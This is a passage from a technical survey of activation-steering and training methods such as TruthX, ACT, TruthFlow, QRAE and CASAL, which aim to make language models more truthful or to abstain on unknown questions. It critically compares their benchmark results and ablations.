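| Modules edited | α = −1.0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.11% | 31.29% | 32.40% | 35.66% |
| 5 | 8.57% | 50.45% | 56.81% | 62.72% |
| 10 | 7.71% | 51.70% | 59.47% | 65.45% |

Editing one module has little effect, and editing five gives most of the benefit of ten. With ten modules, a strength (α) of 0.1 produces 59% of the full improvement. The scores are still rising at α = 1.0, so we can't tell from these settings where stronger editing would begin to lower them, as it eventually did with ITI.

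Zhang and colleagues set the editing strength α to 1.0 for free answers and 4.5 for multiple-choice questions, choosing both values on the validation set. A multiple-choice test can tolerate a stronger edit because the model writes nothing, so damage to its writing doesn't show. The best-known scores for the two formats therefore come from differently edited models. A user would have to choose one strength, and the multiple-choice (MC1) score at α = 1.0 could be lower.

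### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

TruthX roughly doubled the True\*Info score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 31.90% to 65.45%. The share of truthful answers rose from 36.96% to 72.95%, and the share of informative answers rose from 86.29% to 89.72%, so on this model the improvement did not come from declining to answer. MC1 rose from 34.64% to 54.22%. Zhang and colleagues report improvements in all the benchmark's categories.

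The paper's comparison with earlier methods is less reliable than these figures. The scores for CCS and supervised fine-tuning are identical to those Li and colleagues published for the older LLaMA-7B, but the paper lists them beside results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The strongest competitor on free answers was Truth Forest, an extension of ITI, with a True\*Info score of 54.56%.

An outside group has reproduced one of the multiple-choice scores. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, applied the released TruthX weights to Llama-2-7B, the base model without chat training, and obtained an MC1 of 50.67%, compared with 49.94% in the original paper. The two papers differ more on the unedited model's score, which is 24.60% in one and 31.82% in the other, so the improvement is either 26 or 18 points. Rerunning the released weights confirms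 that the trained auto-encoder works as described, but it doesn't test whether training a new one would give the same result.

### Thirteen models

Zhang and colleagues trained TruthX for 13 open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage before and after editing.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | True\*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 18.7 → 47.6 | 93.2 → 91.8 | 17.4 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 49.0 |
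| Alpaca-7B | 15.7 → 49.7 | 97.3 → 94.7 | 15.3 → 47.1 | 31.8 → 42.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.6 → 79.1 | 86.3 → 64.6 | 21.2 → 51.1 | 31.8 → 49.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.0 → 73.0 | 86.3 → 89.7 | 31.9 → 65.5 | 34.6 → 54.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.6 → 73.4 | 87.4 → 91.6 | 40.8 → 67.2 | 34.8 → 54.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 38.1 → 68.5 | 77.7 → 85.6 | 29.6 → 58.6 | 36.1 → 50.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 42.5 → 73.2 | 66.8 → 49.9 | 28.4 → 36.6 | 32.4 → 52.9 |
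| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 37.8 → 63.9 | 84.7 → 89.5 | 32.0 → 57.2 | 38.7 → 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.3 → 74.9 | 78.5 → 84.5 | 38.7 → 63.3 | 52.3 → 56.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 37.9 → 86.9 | 71.6 → 38.1 | 27.2 → 33.1 | 28.5 → 51.3 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 47.9 → 93.4 | 67.0 → 38.8 | 32.0 → 36.2 | 36.5 → 50.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 73.1 → 64.0 | 35.1 → 88.5 | 25.7 → 56.7 | 31.1 → 41.5 |
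| ChatGLM3-6B | 59.6 → 80.5 | 49.8 → 39.7 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 29.6 → 36.1 |

True\*Info improved by about 21 points on average, but no model's gain was close to that. Nine models gained between 25 and 34 points, and the other four gained between 2 and 8. ChatGLM3-6B improved the least, from 29.69% to 31.94%.

In the four models with weak results, the edit raised truthfulness by 21 to 49 points but lowered the share of informative answers. In the two Baichuan models, that share fell from about 70% to below 40%. Llama-2-7B also gave a smaller share of informative answers, but its truthfulness rose enough to outweigh the loss.

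ChatGLM3-6B-Base's True\*Info score rose by 31 points, one of the largest improvements in the table, while its share of truthful answers fell by nine points. The unedited model mostly gave uninformative answers, which count as truthful, whereas the edited model answered the questions and got more of them wrong. The edit may well have made the model more useful, but it did not make it more truthful.

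MC1 gives a different ranking of the models. Baichuan2-7B-Base improved the most on MC1, by 23 points, but had one of the smallest improvements on free answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which started with by far the highest MC1, improved by only 4 points. Park and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with plain mean-difference steering, which helped their weakest model most. All 13 models date from 2024 or before, so the table doesn't show how much TruthX would add to a current model that already answers most TruthfulQA questions correctly.

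### Which parts do the work

The next table lists the MC1 scores that Zhang and colleagues obtained on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they changed the direction or removed part of the method.

| Version | MC1 |
|---|---|
| No editing | 34.64% |
| TruthX with δ | 54.22% |
| Opposite direction, −δ | 15.54% |
| Random direction in the truthful space | 35.04% |
| Random direction at right angles to δ | 34.88% |
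| Direction from the semantic space | 34.64% |
| No contrastive loss | 34.64% |
| All tokens instead of shared ones | 41.62% |
| No semantic space | 43.70% |
| Simple addition instead of attention | 44.19% |
| No editing loss | 45.41% |

Reversing the edit (−δ) gives the best evidence that the direction affects how the model ranks true and false answers. It lowers MC1 by 19 points, almost exactly as much as the normal edit raises it. The resulting score is slightly below the 17–20% expected from guessing, so the reversed edit makes the model favour the false options. General damage to the model would more likely have pushed the score towards chance with either edit.

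The random directions are weaker evidence. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to δ, so the two random controls are nearly the same test. The contrastive loss also pulls all truthful vectors together and all untruthful vectors together, which may leave so little variation along other directions that the decoder barely responds to them. A stricter control would use edits that change the activation by the same amount as Δ does.

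Editing along the semantic direction had no effect on MC1, but it made some answers less fluent. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the edited answers, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Editing in the semantic space produced many more outliers with very high perplexity than editing in the truthful space, and some of these answers contained repeated or odd tokens. This supports the claim that the semantic vector holds features needed for fluent text.

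The contrastive loss matters most of the individual parts, since the improvement disappears without it. This is likely because the reconstruction and editing losses can both be low if the "truthful" vector encodes the whole activation. Swapping the truthful vectors would then swap everything, which would satisfy the editing loss, but nothing would arrange the vectors by truth.

TruthX keeps 7 of the 20 points when it uses all tokens instead of shared ones. The separate semantic space matters less than the method's name suggests, since TruthX keeps 9 of the 20 points without it. But that space was mainly meant to protect the model's writing, and the ablations measure only multiple-choice accuracy, so they don't test how removing it affects written answers.

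The method also works with much smaller vectors and much less data. Reducing the latent vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 lowers True\*Info only from 65.45% to 63.58%, although "I have no comment" answers rise from 87 to 147. On free answers, vectors of 512 numbers do slightly better than the chosen 1,024, at 67.33%. With only 40 questions, 30 for training and 10 for validation, True\*Info still reaches 63.77%, about 94% of the improvement from using 408 questions.

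A model can't learn the facts behind hundreds of questions from thirty others, so this result fits the idea that TruthX brings out something the model already contains. It also means that δ must represent something simple and common across TruthfulQA. That could be truthfulness, but it could also be a cautious way of answering.

### One answer, edited both ways

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat what happens if you find a penny and pick it up. The unedited model answered that you will have good luck for the rest of the day. Edited with δ, it answered that you will gain no money or other benefit, and explained that a US penny is worth one cent. This answer is slightly wrong, because you would gain the cent. Edited with −δ, the model answered that you will travel to a magical land of pennies and rainbows.

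The negative edit made the model joke rather than insist on the superstition. It produced jokes in many other examples too, about unicorns, dragons or people who turn into watermelons, although the false answers in TruthfulQA are mostly things that people believe. Sometimes the edited model repeated the popular error, for instance that Paul Revere shouted "The British are coming!" The direction therefore seems to combine truth with tone, ranging from playful invention to sober caution.

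In the paper's examples, positive edits make the model's answers more cautious. Four of the five edited answers to questions about fiction open with "There is no", while none of the unedited ones do. This caution suits a benchmark with many questions that contain false assumptions. When asked who said "Let them eat cake", the unedited model named Marie Antoinette, while the edited model correctly replied that there is no evidence she said it.

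The same edit can also replace a correct answer with a false one. The unedited model correctly answered that CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. After the positive edit, it answered that the Large Hadron Collider ran no experiments that year because of repairs. After the negative edit, its answer still included the Higgs boson but added a disco party. When asked what Nixon meant by "I am not a crook", the unedited model correctly mentioned Watergate, but the positively edited model invented a quotation about first ladies.

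Another answer has the cautious style but doesn't address the question. The edited model was asked whether climate change will definitely lead to human extinction, and it replied that scientists have no consensus that life expectancy in the United States is 78 years. The figure comes from an example in the standard prompt.

These cases raise the question of whether the automatic grading is reliable. Lin and colleagues found that a fine-tuned GPT-3 judge matched human verdicts on truthfulness 90–96% of the time for models it had not seen in training. Random errors at that rate could not produce an improvement of 36 points. But the judge was trained in 2021 on answers from unedited models, and an edit that adds phrases typical of true answers might bias it toward marking false answers as true. Human grading of a sample of edited answers would show whether this happens.

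### What the two halves of TruthfulQA can show

Zhang and colleagues train one TruthX model on each half of the benchmark and test it on the other half. They split the 408 questions in the training half into three quarters for training and one quarter for validation. The auto-encoder therefore cannot have memorised the test questions or their reference answers.

The two halves still resemble each other closely. TruthfulQA has separate questions on whether all Muslims are Muslims, all Christians are Christian, all Jews are Jews and all plants are plants. A random split would have a seven in eight chance of putting at least one of these four in each half. The halves also share a style, as they did for ITI, so an edit that only made the model deny the assumption behind a question would do well on both.

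*Judging by the Cover* tests how well style alone separates true answers from false ones. It trains a simple classifier on six features of the answer text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how varied they are. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time without using the question, even though both answers to a question were always on the same side of the split. Splitting TruthfulQA by question does not remove such cues, because they occur throughout the benchmark.

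When a test shows all the options at once, a model can often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. TruthX is less exposed to this flaw because Zhang and colleagues use the original MC1 calculation, in which the edited model never sees the options side by side. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, nearly all models did better with only two options, which suggests that they were not relying on the trick. This is reassuring about ordinary models but provides little evidence about an edit learned from TruthfulQA answers.

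The choice of training data can greatly change the result. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a learned adapter improved the TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points when 27.2% of the benchmark overlapped with its training data, and by 1.0 point when the data came from elsewhere. Seeing test questions probably explains some of the larger improvement, and TruthX's two-fold split prevents this. Familiarity with the benchmark's style may also have contributed, and the split does not remove that effect. Without retraining, TruthX improved accuracy by at most 4.7 points on the other benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

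A more direct test is to reverse the cues. *Judging by the Cover* did this with 131 new questions about similar misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. The researchers had a language model write the questions and answers, then checked the results. They told the model to use the negations, hedges and extra length that usually mark true answers in the false ones, and to write the true answers as plain assertions. They then trained classifiers on TruthfulQA using the internal representations of nine models, and five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance on the new pairs. The Llama-3.2-3B classifier was right 26.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% on factual questions with naturally written answers. Its accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0% when it was trained on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the cues removed.

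## Does fitting the edit to each question work better?

Edits that adapt to the question have raised TruthfulQA scores, but much of the improvement seems to come from other features of the same methods. The gains are small on other kinds of questions.

### What a fixed vector gets wrong

A fixed edit such as ITI's also shifts activations that need no correction. When they do need one, the vector may have the wrong direction or length. Suppose one question needs a shift of (2, 0) and another needs (0, 2). Applying the average, (1, 1), to both moves each activation half the required distance in the right direction and equally far in a perpendicular direction.

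In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each question, they averaged the layer 13 activations over a correct answer and over an incorrect one, then drew an arrow from the incorrect average to the correct one. In a two-dimensional projection, some arrows follow the general trend and others point elsewhere, even against it. Some of this scatter is probably noise, because each arrow comes from a single pair of answers and also reflects their wording.

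Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Activation Steering* that the arrows for questions in the same TruthfulQA category tend to cluster. They take this as a sign that different kinds of hallucination need different corrections. But the clusters may partly reflect phrasing, because the categories also differ in format. For example, many questions in "Confusion: People" describe a lesser-known person and end with a prompt such as "His name is Donald what?"

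### Truth Forest: several directions in one vector

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, keep the fixed edit of ITI but build it from several directions. They train three linear probes for each attention head, one after another, on the same labelled answers. The loss is

L = L_ce + λ Σ |θᵢ · θⱼ| + μ‖θ‖².

L_ce is the usual classification loss, the middle term penalises overlap between probes, and the last term keeps the weights small. The overlap penalty pushes the probes towards right angles, so each has to find a different trace of truthfulness. Chen and colleagues then merge them:

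Θ = e⁻¹θ₁ + e⁻²θ₂ + e⁻³θ₃  
x′ = x + Σ Q (a + ασΘ).

This is ITI's formula with Θ in place of θ, so every question still gets the same edit. If the probes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, Θ lies about 21 degrees from the first probe, so the other two probes don't change the direction much.

Another change, Random Peek, matters more. ITI uses activations from the end of finished answers, but a model being steered is usually in the middle of one. Random Peek cuts each training answer off at a random point and records the activation there. Chen and colleagues learned the edit from one half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other. LLaMA-7B's True\*Info rose from 29.6% to 36.7% with the three probes alone, to 49.7% with Random Peek alone and to 50.2% with both. A plain mean-difference vector with Random Peek reached 63.2%, though it disturbed the model's ordinary predictions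 more. The highest-scoring version of Truth Forest therefore uses a single direction in each head.

The paper's headline result is that the share of truthful answers from Llama-2-7B rose from 40.8% to 74.5%. True\*Info rose less, from 37.5% to 56.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 92% to 75%. On the chat version, True\*Info rose from 58.6% to 76.7%, but some of the corrected answers are refusals. In the "Confusion: People" category, the edit corrected 14 of 23 answers, and at least ten of the 14 became "I have no comment".

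### Adaptive Activation Steering: a strength for each input

Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) sorts the training questions into clusters by their arrows and trains a separate probe for each cluster and head. While the model writes, it applies

x′ = x + Σₕ Q [a + α Σ_c (1 − p_c(a) + β) v_c].

Here p_c(a) is the probability of "truthful" according to the probe for cluster c, v_c is that probe's weight vector, and α and β are constants. With β = 0, the edit shifts an activation along v_c by 0.1α when p_c(a) is 0.9 and by 0.8α when it is 0.2.

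ACT doesn't assign a new question to a cluster. It adds the vectors of all clusters every time, and only their strengths vary. This affects how to read the paper's ablation on LLaMA-7B, which again used one half of TruthfulQA for training and the other for testing:

| Version | True\*Info |
|---|---|
| No editing | 23.1% |
| One vector, constant strength | 27.6% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7% |
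| Several vectors, constant strength | 40.4% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength (ACT) | 42.3% |

Adaptive strength adds about 2 points, with one vector or several. Using several vectors adds about 13 points, but at constant strength they sum to one fixed vector in each head. Most of ACT's improvement therefore doesn't depend on adapting the edit to the question. It could come from a larger total edit or from editing more heads, since each cluster selects its own heads.

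ACT is also one of the few methods whose answers people have graded. Ten experts' grades showed LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers rising from 23.4% to 47.9%, while the automatic judge's scores showed a rise from 24.0% to 58.0%. The judge's score was close to the experts' for the unedited answers but about 10 points too high for the edited ones. That gap would be expected if steering adds phrases that the judge tends to score as truthful. The problem did not appear on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the improvement was 14.0 points by the experts' grades and 11.5 by the judge's.

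In models above 7 billion parameters, steering produced "I have no comment" more often, and *Adaptive Activation Steering* concludes that such methods do not scale well on their own. With example answers in the prompt, ACT raised True\*Info by 7.1 points in LLaMA-7B and by 1.6 points in LLaMA-65B.

### Spectral editing: weakening some directions

Instead of adding a vector, spectral editing changes how much each direction contributes to the activation. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, record three activations for each training question: h for the prompt alone, h⁺ after a truthful answer and h⁻ after a hallucinated one. From these they compute two matrices,

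Ω⁺ = average of h(h⁺)ᵀ  
Ω⁻ = average of h(h⁻)ᵀ,

which describe how the prompt's activation varies together with each kind of answer. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, ranks directions by how strongly the two vary together. U⁺ contains the strongest directions for truthful answers, and U⁻ contains the weakest ones for hallucinated answers. The edit is

z′ = s ⊙ (U⁺U⁺ᵀz + U⁻U⁻ᵀz),

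where z is the output of a feed-forward module and s rescales each entry to its original overall size. Each product keeps only the part of z that lies along its chosen directions. A direction in both sets counts twice and a direction in one set counts once, so the edit weakens directions that go with hallucination. The matrices are the same for every question, but the size and direction of the change depend on z.

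Qiu and colleagues computed the matrices from 2,000 examples in HaluEval, a collection of factual and hallucinated answers, so all of TruthfulQA was new to the method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC1 rose from 36.96% to 39.41%. Reversing the matrices lowered it to 35.13%, which suggests that the directions are related to truth. The share of written answers that were both truthful and informative barely changed, from 33.29% to 33.66%. On five other models, MC1 rose by 0.1 to 0.8 points, with the smallest gain on Llama-2-70B.

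### TruthFlow: a predicted correction

TruthFlow goes further and computes a new vector from each question before the model has written any of its answer. For a training question, let h be the activation at the question's last token, and let d be the average activation over the correct answer minus the average over the incorrect one. A network v learns to move along the straight line from h to d. At time t, between 0 and 1, the point on that line is z_t = (1 − t)h + td, and the loss is

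L = ‖(d − h) − v(z_t, t)‖².

For a new question, TruthFlow starts at h and follows the network's output in small steps until t = 1. The end point is the predicted correction d̂. TruthFlow then projects d̂ onto the main directions of the training corrections (10 to 20 are enough) and adds the result to every token at one layer:

x′ = x + αPd̂,

where P is the projection. The researchers trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions, tested on the other 409 and used GPT-4 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, True\*Info rose from 47.97% to 61.15%, compared with 49.32% for ITI. The gains on all six models ranged from 1.3 to 15.0 points.

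Without the projection, however, Llama-3 scored only 48.18%, so the predicted vector alone barely helped. Gemma-2-9B kept 6.4 of the 15.0 points it had gained. The projection removes much of what is specific to one question and keeps what the training corrections have in common, which suggests that a good part of TruthFlow's success comes from shared directions. The ablation does not test a fixed vector with the same projection, which would show how much the question-specific part adds.

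### QRAE: new heads and new vectors

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, let both the heads and the vectors depend on the question. Their method, QRAE, uses one small network to predict how well each head separates true from false answers to the question at hand. The network learns to predict

s = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (σ⁺ + σ⁻),

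where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are a head's average activations for truthful and untruthful answers to one question, and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the variances around them. QRAE edits the 48 heads with the highest predictions. A second network, π, takes a head's ordinary mean-difference vector d̄ and its activation a, and produces an adjusted vector:

a′ = a + 20 s̃ π(d̄, a),

where s̃ is the predicted score. Training rewards π for making truthful answers more probable, compared with an edit that uses d̄ unchanged, and for favouring the best answer over other truthful ones.

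Liao and colleagues trained and tested QRAE on separate halves of TruthfulQA. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, QRAE raised True\*Info from 62.0% to 85.1% and MC1 from 39.1% to 63.3%. With the ordinary vector d̄, choosing heads for each question gave a True\*Info of 74.2%, compared with 69.0% for ITI's fixed choice and 65.8% for random heads. Adjusting only the vectors gave 83.3%, so most of the improvement came from the second network.

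QRAE's lead could also come from its training objective. It trains its edit directly on the probabilities of right and wrong answers, whereas the other methods compute theirs from activations. Comparing QRAE with a single vector per head trained on the same objective would show how much of the gain requires a different vector for each question.

### Comparisons on the same model

Scores from these papers can't be combined into a ranking. Five papers tested the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported scores of 31.9% (TruthX), 33.3% (spectral editing), 44.6% (TruthFlow), 48.6% (ACT) and 58.6% (Truth Forest). One reason for the differences is that the papers used different judges. OpenAI retired the original grading models, so the ACT paper used a replacement and the TruthFlow paper used GPT-4.

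Comparisons are more informative when one team runs several methods on the same model. In the Llama-3 tests by Liao and colleagues, True\*Info was 73.2% with Truth Forest, 72.6% with ACT, 72.3% with spectral editing and 69.0% with ITI. ACT's adaptive strength gave it no visible advantage over Truth Forest's fixed edit.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compared a fixed mean-difference vector with edits whose direction or size depends on the activation. Their method, COBRAS, moves an activation towards nearby truthful examples and away from nearby untruthful ones. Across four models, it scored 2.0 to 7.1 points higher on True\*Info than the fixed vector. SphericalSteer, which rotates the activation by an amount that depends on its position, scored below the fixed vector on three of the four models. Adapting the edit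 can therefore help on TruthfulQA, but by much less than comparisons with an unedited model suggest.

### Deciding whether to edit at all

Dalili and colleagues also tested the steered models on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They added a gate that measures how far a prompt's activation lies from the untruthful examples in TruthfulQA, and shrinks the edit if the distance is large. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. ODESteer, another adaptive method, moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one.

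| Method | True\*Info | True\*Info, gated | Maths | Maths, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | – | 48.7% | – |
| Fixed vector | 61.0% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 58.2% | 20.4% | 49.5% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 63.6% | 1.3% | 47.7% |

Without the gate, two of the three adaptive methods harmed maths performance far more than the fixed vector did. Adding the gate removed nearly all of this harm but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 2 to 5 points, and it worked just as well with the fixed vector. Deciding whether to edit was more useful here than adjusting the direction to each question. But the maths and TruthfulQA prompts had different formats, so the gate may partly be responding to format.

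A hallucination detector could also help decide when to intervene. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, developed the Truthfulness Separator Vector, which helps flag false answers but does not correct them. Adding it to the activations moves truthful and hallucinated outputs into tighter, more distinct clusters. The researchers train the vector on a small labelled set, then assign labels to the model's unlabelled outputs and continue training on those with the most confident labels.

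### Questions unlike the training set

The added flexibility has mainly helped on TruthfulQA. The next table shows how many points each method gained on benchmarks other than the one it was trained on. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Method | Learned from | Tested on | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
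| Truth Forest | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | MC1 | 0.4 |
| ACT | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | Multiple choice | 1.9 |
| ACT | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Multiple choice | 1.9 |
| Spectral editing | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MC1 | 2.5 |
| TruthFlow | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | True\*Info | 0.01 |
| TruthFlow | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | True\*Info | 0.9 |
| TruthFlow | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | True\*Info | 1.1 |
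| QRAE | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | MC1 | 5.2 |
| QRAE | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MC1 | 3.7 |

ITI, which uses a fixed edit, had already gained 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other benchmarks, so the results for Truth Forest and ACT are no improvement. QRAE transfers best, but it gained only 5.2 points on Natural Questions, compared with 24.2 on TruthfulQA. When Liao and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions instead, it gained 17.2 points there, so it can't learn most of what it needs for those questions from TruthfulQA. Their transfer test also didn't compare QRAE with a fixed vector.

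In TruthFlow's transfer test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ITI, which applies a fixed edit, lowered True\*Info by 9 to 18 points on the three benchmarks, while TruthFlow left it almost unchanged. Dalili and colleagues found a similar pattern with COBRAS on Llama-3.1-8B. With the strictest gate, accuracy was 66.9% on Natural Questions (67.1% without steering) and 86.6% on TriviaQA (87.0% without steering). With the loosest gate, it fell to 60.3% and 84.5%. On unfamiliar questions, a well-fitted edit can avoid much of the harm that a fixed edit does, but so far it has made few additional answers true.

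## Can the direction be used in training instead?

Training can build the effect of steering into a model's weights. The best-documented result is a model that more often declines questions it can't answer. Declining is often the best response available, since no edit can supply a missing fact. Training also saves computation when an edit depends on the question, because the edit no longer has to run alongside the model. ITI's fixed vectors don't need training for this, since they can already be stored in the model as a bias.

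### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that separate known from unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest.

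They searched among the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Most of the numbers aⱼ are zero for any given activation. Ferrando and colleagues scored each direction dⱼ by taking the share of known entities for which aⱼ was above zero and subtracting the same share for unknown entities. They chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, so it had to work for films and cities as well as players. The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another, which responded to unknown entities, was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

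These directions affect whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown direction to the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused one about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known direction had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

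Adding the unknown direction may also interfere with recall. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts about an entity to the end of the question. Adding the direction made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even when the model could normally recall facts about the entity.

A model may recognise an actor's name without knowing who the actor's mother was. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a direction that predicts whether the model's answer will be right, using only questions that the model attempted. The best one in the smaller chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

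### CASAL: training one layer to imitate steering

In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a known-unknown direction to train a model to abstain. CASAL stands for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning. "Amortized" means that steering adds computation once, during training, instead of at every answer.

CASAL begins by sorting the training questions by how often the model answers them correctly. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness. Questions with at least seven right answers go into the known set, and those with at least seven wrong answers go into the unknown set. CASAL drops the rest. In PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama-3.1-8B had 3,565 known questions and 9,931 unknown ones. In TriviaQA, it had about 97,000 known and 31,000 unknown.

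Next, CASAL records the activation a(x) at the last token of each question x, before the model has written anything. It computes the average over the known questions, m_k, and the average over the unknown ones, m_u. The difference gives two steering vectors that point in opposite directions:

v_k = m_k − m_u  
v_u = m_u − m_k.

Each question then gets a target activation, moved further towards its own side:

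t(x) = a(x) + αv_k for known questions  
t(x) = a(x) + αv_u for unknown questions.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues used layer 16 and a strength of α = 4. At this strength, each average moves away from the other by four times the original distance between them, so the average targets are nine times as far apart as the original averages.

In the last step, CASAL trains part of that one layer to produce the targets. The layer receives the usual activation from the layer below, and its new output â(x) should match t(x). The loss is the mean squared distance, computed separately for the two sets and added up:

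L = average of ‖t(x) − â(x)‖² over known questions + the same average over unknown questions.

The trained weights then replace the originals, and the model runs without an added vector. Training one of the two main weight matrices in the layer's feed-forward module is enough. That matrix has about 59 million entries, or 1% of the model's weights.

The squared error has a useful consequence for questions that are hard to classify. Suppose that, with the two sets weighted equally, a fraction p of the questions with a certain activation are known. Their targets are a + αv_k with probability p and a − αv_k otherwise. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the targets:

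â = a + α(2p − 1)v_k.

If p is 0.9, the push is 0.8α towards the known side. If p is 0.1, the push is 0.8α towards the unknown side, and if p is 0.5, there is no push. A sufficiently flexible layer would therefore learn an edit that depends on how likely the model is to know the answer. A constant bias can't do this, because it applies the same push to every question.

CASAL's vectors come from the end of the question, so they can only reflect whether the model is likely to answer correctly, not which answer is true. The training teaches the model to answer questions it is likely to get right and to abstain on the rest. It doesn't help the model find a right answer that it would otherwise miss.

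This matters for common misconceptions. If a model repeats the mirror superstition ten times out of ten, that question would be placed in the unknown set, even though the model is very familiar with the subject. If the direction mainly reflects familiarity, the trained model may keep answering such questions confidently. Yang and colleagues tested questions about facts, not misconceptions, so whether this happens is still unknown.

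The direction could also reflect the kind of question. In PopQA, the known questions for Llama-3.1-8B include 508 of the 645 about capitals but only 33 of the 584 about birthplaces, so the difference between the known and unknown averages is partly a difference between these two kinds of question. A layer could do fairly well on PopQA if the model declined every birthplace question. Tests on other datasets help to rule this out.

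### Fewer guesses and some lost answers

Yang and colleagues report that CASAL reduces hallucinations by 30–40% on short questions. Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model answers without using a listed refusal phrase, such as "cannot confirm" or "do not have". The reductions in the next table range from 18 to 52 percentage points. Every row is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct except the last two, which use questions about images.

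| Trained on | Tested on | Hallucination rate, unknown questions | Accuracy, known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | Same part | 48.2% → 20.5% | 94.2% → 92.0% |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | TriviaQA, web part | 50.7% → 32.4% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA, group 1 | Same group | 74.9% → 22.5% | 90.8% → 85.2% |
| PopQA, group 1 | PopQA, group 2 | 74.4% → 23.4% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
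| TriviaQA | EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 95.8% |
| WorldCuisines | WorldCuisines | 72.4% → 33.3% | 76.7% → 90.4% |
| Landmarks | Landmarks | 75.8% → 31.3% | 90.8% → 99% |

CASAL is much more useful on obscure facts than on general trivia, because the model knows fewer of the answers to begin with. On 1,000 PopQA questions with the same mix of known and unknown as the full set, CASAL would prevent about 375 guesses and lose about 18 right answers at the rates in the fourth row. On 1,000 questions from the web part of TriviaQA, where Llama-3.1-8B knows almost three quarters of the answers, it would prevent about 49 guesses and lose about 42 right answers.

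The next table compares CASAL with three standard ways to fine-tune a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. All figures are for known questions, where a good method should keep refusals low and accuracy high.

| Method | PopQA refusals | PopQA accuracy | TriviaQA refusals | TriviaQA accuracy | EntityQA refusals | EntityQA accuracy |
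|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.19% | 91.08% | 7.93% | 95.82% | 8.94% | 88.59% |
| SFT | 20.32% | 82.89% | 10.01% | 92.45% | 11.08% | 85.75% |
| DPO | 21.79% | 90.25% | 14.37% | 95.30% | 17.66% | 89.84% |
| GRPO | 17.48% | 85.78% | 17.77% | 91.67% | 16.67% | 85.48% |
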